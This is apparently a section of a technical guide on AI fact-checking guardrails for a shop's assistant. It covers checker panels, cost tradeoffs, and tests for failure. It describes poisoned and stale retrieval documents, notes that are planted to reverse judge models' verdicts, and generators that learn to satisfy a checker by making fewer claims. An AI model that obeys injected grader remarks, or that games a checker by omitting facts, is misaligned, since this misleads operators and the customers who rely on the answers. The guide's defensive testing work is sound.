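A second model can't correct an error that it also makes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev and Decider with three low-priced language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, answers and conversations. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts were the same wrong answer, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. For Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5 percent.

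Even with cutoffs chosen in hindsight, no cascade with Jev first and a low-priced language model second beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. A cascade never escalates Jev's confident errors, but escalating them would have corrected very few, because more expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8 percent of them. Cascades with Jev first did save money, matching the best language model at less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets.

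The 96 percent figure probably overstates the problem for fact-checking. Most of these judgments were ratings on a scale. Where several people had rated the same item, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of these errors may be reasonable opinions. Still, Jev and Astra also shared many errors on Do Rosario and Atef's factual claims.

Liu and colleagues' results on RAGTruth are a partial counterexample. GPT-6 Sol was so much stricter than Decider that the two models must have disagreed on at least a quarter of the responses. But raising Decider's threshold might remove much of that difference, which would mean the models differ more in strictness than in which errors they can detect.

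Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it looks, because models can make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods which estimate accuracy from agreement usually assume independent errors. If two checkers both fail to treat clearance goods as sale goods, their verdicts match and the software has no sign of the error.

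### Panels of checkers

A panel combines several models' verdicts on the same claim. The rule for combining them determines which kind of mistake becomes rarer. Suppose two checkers each flag 10 percent of supported claims and miss 30 percent of unsupported ones, and their errors are independent. If the software flags a claim only when both checkers do, false alarms fall to 1 percent but misses rise to 51 percent. If one flag is enough, misses fall to 9 percent but false alarms rise to 19 percent. When the checkers tend to make the same errors, these rates change less.

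Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, counts a contradiction only if two models agree. Two decision models check every claim. If both confidently find it supported, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system sends the claim to a frontier model. If the models still disagree, a weighted vote decides. The decision models settled 20 percent of the test claims without the frontier model, and 98.7 percent of those verdicts were correct. They outvoted the frontier model on 175 claims and were right on 144 of them.

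On a sample of 2,992 claims, the panel raised fewer false alarms than the frontier model alone, keeping 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims, but it caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.37 points higher, which could be chance. The panel still sends most claims to the frontier model, so it saves little money compared with using that model for everything. Its other advantage is that it stores a record of each model's answers.

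The system's lead over its better decision model is clearer, but it falls from 1.66 points to 0.90 without the small set of news summaries in AggreFact-CNN. The system also flags more supported claims than either decision model does alone, despite the two-model rule, because it checks each part of a claim and passes only claims that reach its highest level of support.

RAIM, which Onofri and Di Pietro introduced in 2026, uses ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and no frontier model. According to Hobbs and Hinson's summary, a logistic regression learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each model, so a model that mostly repeats another should add little. The method also uses the models' outputs to predict whether the panel will beat its best member. On eight benchmarks, it scored about 2.9 points lower than a frontier model at about 1/64 of the price. RAIM could suit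 a bank that has labelled data and can't send its documents elsewhere. For other operators, a single decision model may be better value, since Jev came within a point of Astra at 1/187 of the price, though on different data.

Simply averaging checkers' verdicts is less promising. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* combined a rule-based check with a Claude model on 2,700 RAGTruth answers. The average of their scores ranked the answers slightly worse than Claude did alone (0.841 compared with 0.846), because the rule-based check was weaker. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that no panel using the median verdict was significantly better than its most accurate member.

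### Choosing by the cost of each mistake

Do Rosario and Atef's counts show how often Jev and Astra make the same mistake, so we can use them to compare several arrangements of the two models. Of the 297 supported claims, both models flagged 42, Jev alone flagged 12 and Astra alone flagged 37. The table applies the resulting rates, and those for unsupported claims, to 1,000 of the shop's claims, 80 of them unsupported. The last column shows when each arrangement has the lowest total cost of mistakes.

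| Arrangement | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims flagged | Cheapest when one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 0 | Up to 2 false alarms |
| Flag only if both models do | 20 | 130 | 2 to 13 false alarms |
| Jev alone | 19 | 167 | Never |
| Astra alone | 11 | 245 | 13 to 23 false alarms |
| Flag if either model does | 10 | 282 | 23 to 66 false alarms |
| Flag every claim | 0 | 920 | More than 66 false alarms |

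The shop loses £45 on a false promise and £5 on a false alarm, a ratio of nine, so it should act on a flag only when both models agree. Jev can check every claim, and Astra can review only the ones Jev flags, which would be about 23 percent. At September's prices, that costs roughly $2.10 per thousand claims. Unlike a cascade based on confidence, this setup sends Astra every claim that Jev flags, even with high confidence, and none that Jev passes.

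If a flag from either model is enough to act on, Astra must also check the claims that Jev passes, about 77 percent of the total, at roughly $6.90 per thousand. This suits an insurer or a hospital better than a clothes shop, because a false statement about insurance or medical care can do far more harm than a needless review.

The ratio also depends on how the shop responds to a flag. If it rewrites flagged sentences automatically and values the delay from a false alarm at £1.50, a miss costs 30 times as much as a false alarm, and acting on either model's flag becomes the cheapest choice.

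The boundaries in the table are rough. The difference between using Astra alone and acting on either flag depends on 16 claims. Jev ran at its default threshold and might be competitive on its own with a better one. The boundaries also depend on how often the assistant makes mistakes. If the shop halved the share of unsupported claims to 4 percent, the boundaries would roughly double, and requiring both models to agree would remain the cheapest option until a miss cost about 27 times as much as a false alarm.

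## Text and sources that mislead a checker

A checker can understand both the answer and the reference correctly and still approve a false or useless answer. The reference may be wrong, or the text may contain remarks aimed at the checker. The checker may judge from memory and ignore the reference, or the generating model may have learned to pass by saying very little. A good benchmark score doesn't rule out these failures, because benchmarks use fixed references and ordinary answers.

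### False and planted references

Suppose somebody adds a page to the shop's document store with a false promise of refunds on sale items. The assistant repeats the promise, and the checker correctly finds support for it. The score looks normal, so the shop will find the error only if it compares passed claims with a source outside the document store or a customer asks for a refund on a sale item.

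In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested four RAG system designs on 921 questions, planting one misleading document for each question. In the standard design, where the model receives ten documents at once, the planted document changed 81.9 percent of previously correct answers to the wrong one. The rate was 24.4 percent for a design that works through a much larger set of documents piece by piece. These systems could weigh conflicting documents, but a checker that uses the maximum rule can't, because it passes a claim that any one document supports, however many others contradict it.

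The main protection is to control who can write to the store. Korn lists wiki edits, uploads to shared folders and compromised upstream sources as ways to get text into it, and *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) adds web crawling and automated data pipelines. The shop could let a few named employees edit its approved terms, have a second person approve each change, and log the changes so staff can trace a bad answer to a page. There is little research on protecting the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks, but only four whose main defence is to protect the store or trace failures back to it.

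Checking new pages for false statements isn't enough, because a planted page can mislead with true statements. If a supplier uploads only the favourable test results for a fabric, every claim the assistant draws from them will be supported.

### Outdated references

An outdated document can also mislead a checker, even with no attacker involved. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They gave models an outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without one. A Llama model switched to a wrong answer 30 percent of the time and a Qwen model 37 percent. When instructed to follow the document, the models switched 66 and 75 percent of the time. A checker always works under a similar instruction, so it makes little difference whether the model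 could give the current answer without the document.

Putting a date on the page helps only a little. For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date of the question, but the models adjusted their answers very little. When the text also gave the date the old rule stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less, so a small checker probably shouldn't have to work out which page is current.

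Removing expired pages before the search results reach the checker is safer. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a store that uses a fixed rule to drop superseded facts. Its searches take about 2.1 seconds, while systems that use a language model to rank or verify the results take 16 to 18 seconds. Ahmed and colleagues instead ranked newer documents higher, which reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

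The newest page isn't always the right one. A customer who bought a coat the day before the shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 may still be entitled to the full 30. Each version of a policy therefore needs a start date and an end date, and the software should use the version that applied on the day of purchase. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) similarly recommends that, for scientific claims, both the search and the verdict take the date of the evidence into account.

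### Copies that look like confirmation

An operator who checks claims against the web could require two sources for each, but this helps only if the sources are independent, as two separate measurements would be. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a useful test of independence based on where each source got its evidence. Under this test, two articles based on the same press release count as one source.

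Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9 percent of 200,000 English news articles. They also showed language models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had to rely almost entirely on the reports. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
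|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4, 14 billion parameters | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to them. When given the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the false claims, but it also rejected the true ones about invented people. The note seems to have served as a general warning.

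Removing copies before the models saw the reports worked better. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied lies that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points.

Counting the groups without a model to judge the claim was much less effective. The copy detector recognised 92 percent of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies in circulation it has about a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one, which then counts as a second source. A rule that required two groups accepted 57 percent of the copied lies. It also rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source.

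A detector that compares phrases fails when copied text is reworded. Comparing names, numbers and dates caught 91 percent of the rewrites by one language model, but only 17 percent of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source. Neither method can detect when two outlets agree on a false story without copying each other.

The models in this study judged whether claims were true. A fact-checking guardrail checks only whether a text supports a claim. One report is enough to support a claim, so the software has to count sources in a separate step.

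Software can also look for documents that disagree. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a language model answers the question from each document separately, and an entailment model marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other. The software then keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

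In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered from ten documents, and the researchers tampered with the lowest-ranked one. This cut accuracy from 58.4 to 9.6 percent without the filter, but only from 60.2 to 59.0 percent with it. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if no more than a fifth of the documents are corrupted and the entailment model makes few mistakes. The method also assumes that the majority of documents are right. If four old pages give customers 30 days and one new page gives them 14, the filter will discard the new page, so expired pages must be removed before filtering.

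### Text addressed to the checker

An answer may contain remarks about how the checker should judge it. These could come from a web page or from a customer's message that the assistant repeats. If such remarks influence the checker, its score changes when someone adds text that is irrelevant to the claim.

Subramanian measured this with 14 decision models that chose the better of two answers. After recording their verdicts, Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the worse answer and counted how many correct verdicts it reversed. All the models had instructions to ignore such remarks. The note reversed 0 to 4.7 percent of correct verdicts for five models and 16.7 to 49.0 percent for the other nine. The table shows some of the results, with each model's accuracy on JudgeBench without the note.

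| Model | Parameters | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 27 billion | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Decider | 27 billion | 81.1% | 4.7% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 76.0% | 17.7% |
| Jev | Undisclosed | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| Kev-4B | 4 billion | 66.6% | 32.2% |
| Mercury-Decide | Undisclosed | 79.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a generative model | 4 billion | 65.6% | 77.3% |

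A checker's size and accuracy don't reliably predict how easily it is misled. DReX-Max and Clef are equally large but differ in how easily they are misled, and Jev is slightly more accurate than Decider but about five times as easy to mislead. The larger generative models in the study changed only 0.4 to 2.3 percent of their correct verdicts. Claude Haiku 5.5 became more accurate, possibly because it treated the note as a sign of a problem with the answer.

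Asking separate yes-or-no questions about each answer, instead of asking which answer was better, lowered the rate for eight of the nine vulnerable models. But it made DReX-Max more vulnerable to another kind of inserted text, which reversed 21.7 percent of its verdicts, up from 5.1 percent.

These rates don't transfer directly to claim checking. Subramanian's models often had to choose between two answers without a reference, so a remark about quality could sway the choice. A checker can compare the claim with a policy, which should leave less room for persuasion, though the study didn't test that. Two findings do carry over. Models differ greatly, and an instruction to ignore such remarks isn't enough for many of them.

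Splitting the answer into claims probably helps too. If the remark is in its own sentence, the checker judges it separately, and the policy won't support it. Splitting doesn't provide this protection if the checker reads the whole answer at once, or if the remark is in the reference, which the checker reads with every claim. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) suggests that checkers built on language models may be more vulnerable to instructions hidden in evidence than the small DeBERTa classifier it tested, because they are trained to follow instructions. It also notes that they might be better at comparing passages and noticing a suspicious one. Its experiments don't show which effect is larger.

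### Verdicts from memory

A checker can give the right verdict by relying on what is usually true instead of the evidence. If it approves a 30-day refund period because most shops have one, it will look accurate until it checks a claim about a shop with a different period. This problem shows up when the evidence is removed and the verdict stays the same.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, turned this into a test:

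1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites the sentences it relied on.
2. The software deletes the cited sentences and asks again.
3. It repeats the deletion for four rounds in total.

The test uses only claims that the full text supports or refutes. Once the evidence is gone, a model that relies on it should answer that there isn't enough information, so its accuracy against the original labels should collapse. The researchers measure the drop after the first deletion as

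immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after deletion / accuracy before)

A sensitivity of 100 percent means that the model has lost all of its original accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on FEVER fell from 83.1 to about 46.7 percent, a sensitivity of 43.8 percent. The model still had nearly a third of its original accuracy after the fourth deletion.

| Model on FEVER | Accuracy with all the evidence | Immediate sensitivity |
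|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary training | 96.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with REAL training | 95.7% | 99.1% |

The model trained in the ordinary way was the most accurate and the least dependent on its evidence. Every training example included the evidence, so training never taught the model what to do without it. The researchers' alternative, REAL, uses each claim twice, once with the full text and the correct label, and once with the evidence removed and the label "not enough information". *MiniCheck* applies a similar principle in its synthetic documents, which leave out one necessary sentence at a time.

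REAL reduces accuracy only slightly on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, it scored 74.9 percent, compared with 84.5 for ordinary training. But the ordinarily trained model kept 96 percent of its accuracy there after the sentences it had cited were removed, so some of its lead may come from memory.

If the verdict stays the same after the deletion, that doesn't prove the model used its memory, because another sentence in the text may support the same claim. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this, and for the REAL training data they had three language models look for additional evidence and removed the sentences that a majority picked. The study also covers only generative models with at least 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well a small encoder would do.

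Most small checkers don't cite the sentences they rely on, but an operator can test whether a checker uses its source by deleting or changing the relevant line. If the operator changes a shop's policy from 30 days to 14 and the checker still approves an answer of 30, it isn't using the policy.

### Answers that pass by saying little

The last problem starts with the generating model. Developers can use a checker's verdicts as a training signal, which pushes the model toward text the checker accepts. *MARCH* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning built around checking claims against retrieved documents. An operator can create similar pressure without training by generating several answers and sending the one the checker scores highest.

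Either way, the easiest route to a high score may be to make fewer claims. Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, doesn't fall when the answer omits something. Recall, or coverage, is the share of the relevant facts that the answer states correctly. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The shop's policy contains three facts: refunds are available for 30 days, the period starts at purchase, and sale items don't qualify. The reply "You have 30 days" makes one supported claim, so its precision is 1.00 but its recall is 0.33, for an F1 of 0.50. A reply that states all three facts and adds one unsupported detail has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.86. Choosing the reply with the higher precision would favor the short one, which could mislead a customer who bought a jacket on sale.

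False alarms add to the pressure, because every extra claim gives the checker another chance to block a sound answer.

Scoring coverage as well as precision changed the ranking of the models in Santillana's Formula 1 test. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3, the most precise model, had the lowest F1 score, at 0.61, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least precise, had the highest, at 0.83. In a second test, which used weather forecasts, the most precise model was again not the most complete, but the effect was smaller because a forecast has fewer facts to leave out.

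Someone choosing among these models by precision would have picked the one that left out the most. Santillana compared the models as their makers had released them, so the results don't show that training against a checker makes answers shorter.

If the shop has no list of the facts a good answer to a question should contain, it can track the average number of claims per answer. If that number falls while the pass rate rises, the assistant may be learning to avoid the checker's objections instead of the errors. People should also label some answers not used in training or selection, because a model tuned to satisfy one checker may have learned which errors that checker misses.

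### Tests before untrusted text reaches the checker

The shop can run these tests on a copy of its system:

- **Write access:** Try to add a false page through every route that customers, suppliers and ordinary staff can use. None of these pages should reach the approved store without review.
- **Expired pages:** Put the old and new refund policies in the store together. For purchases on either side of the change, the checker should receive only the version that applied.
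- **Copies:** Add the same false statement three times under different names. The software should count one source.
- **Remarks to the checker:** Take at least 100 unsupported claims that the checker flags correctly, and add irrelevant remarks about grading, first to the answer and then to the reference. Even if no verdict changes, the true rate of reversals could be as high as 3 percent.
- **Missing evidence:** Delete the line that supports a claim, or change its number. The claim should no longer pass.
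- **Coverage:** Compare a complete answer with a correct but evasive one. If the evasive answer scores higher, don't use the score to train the assistant or choose between its answers.
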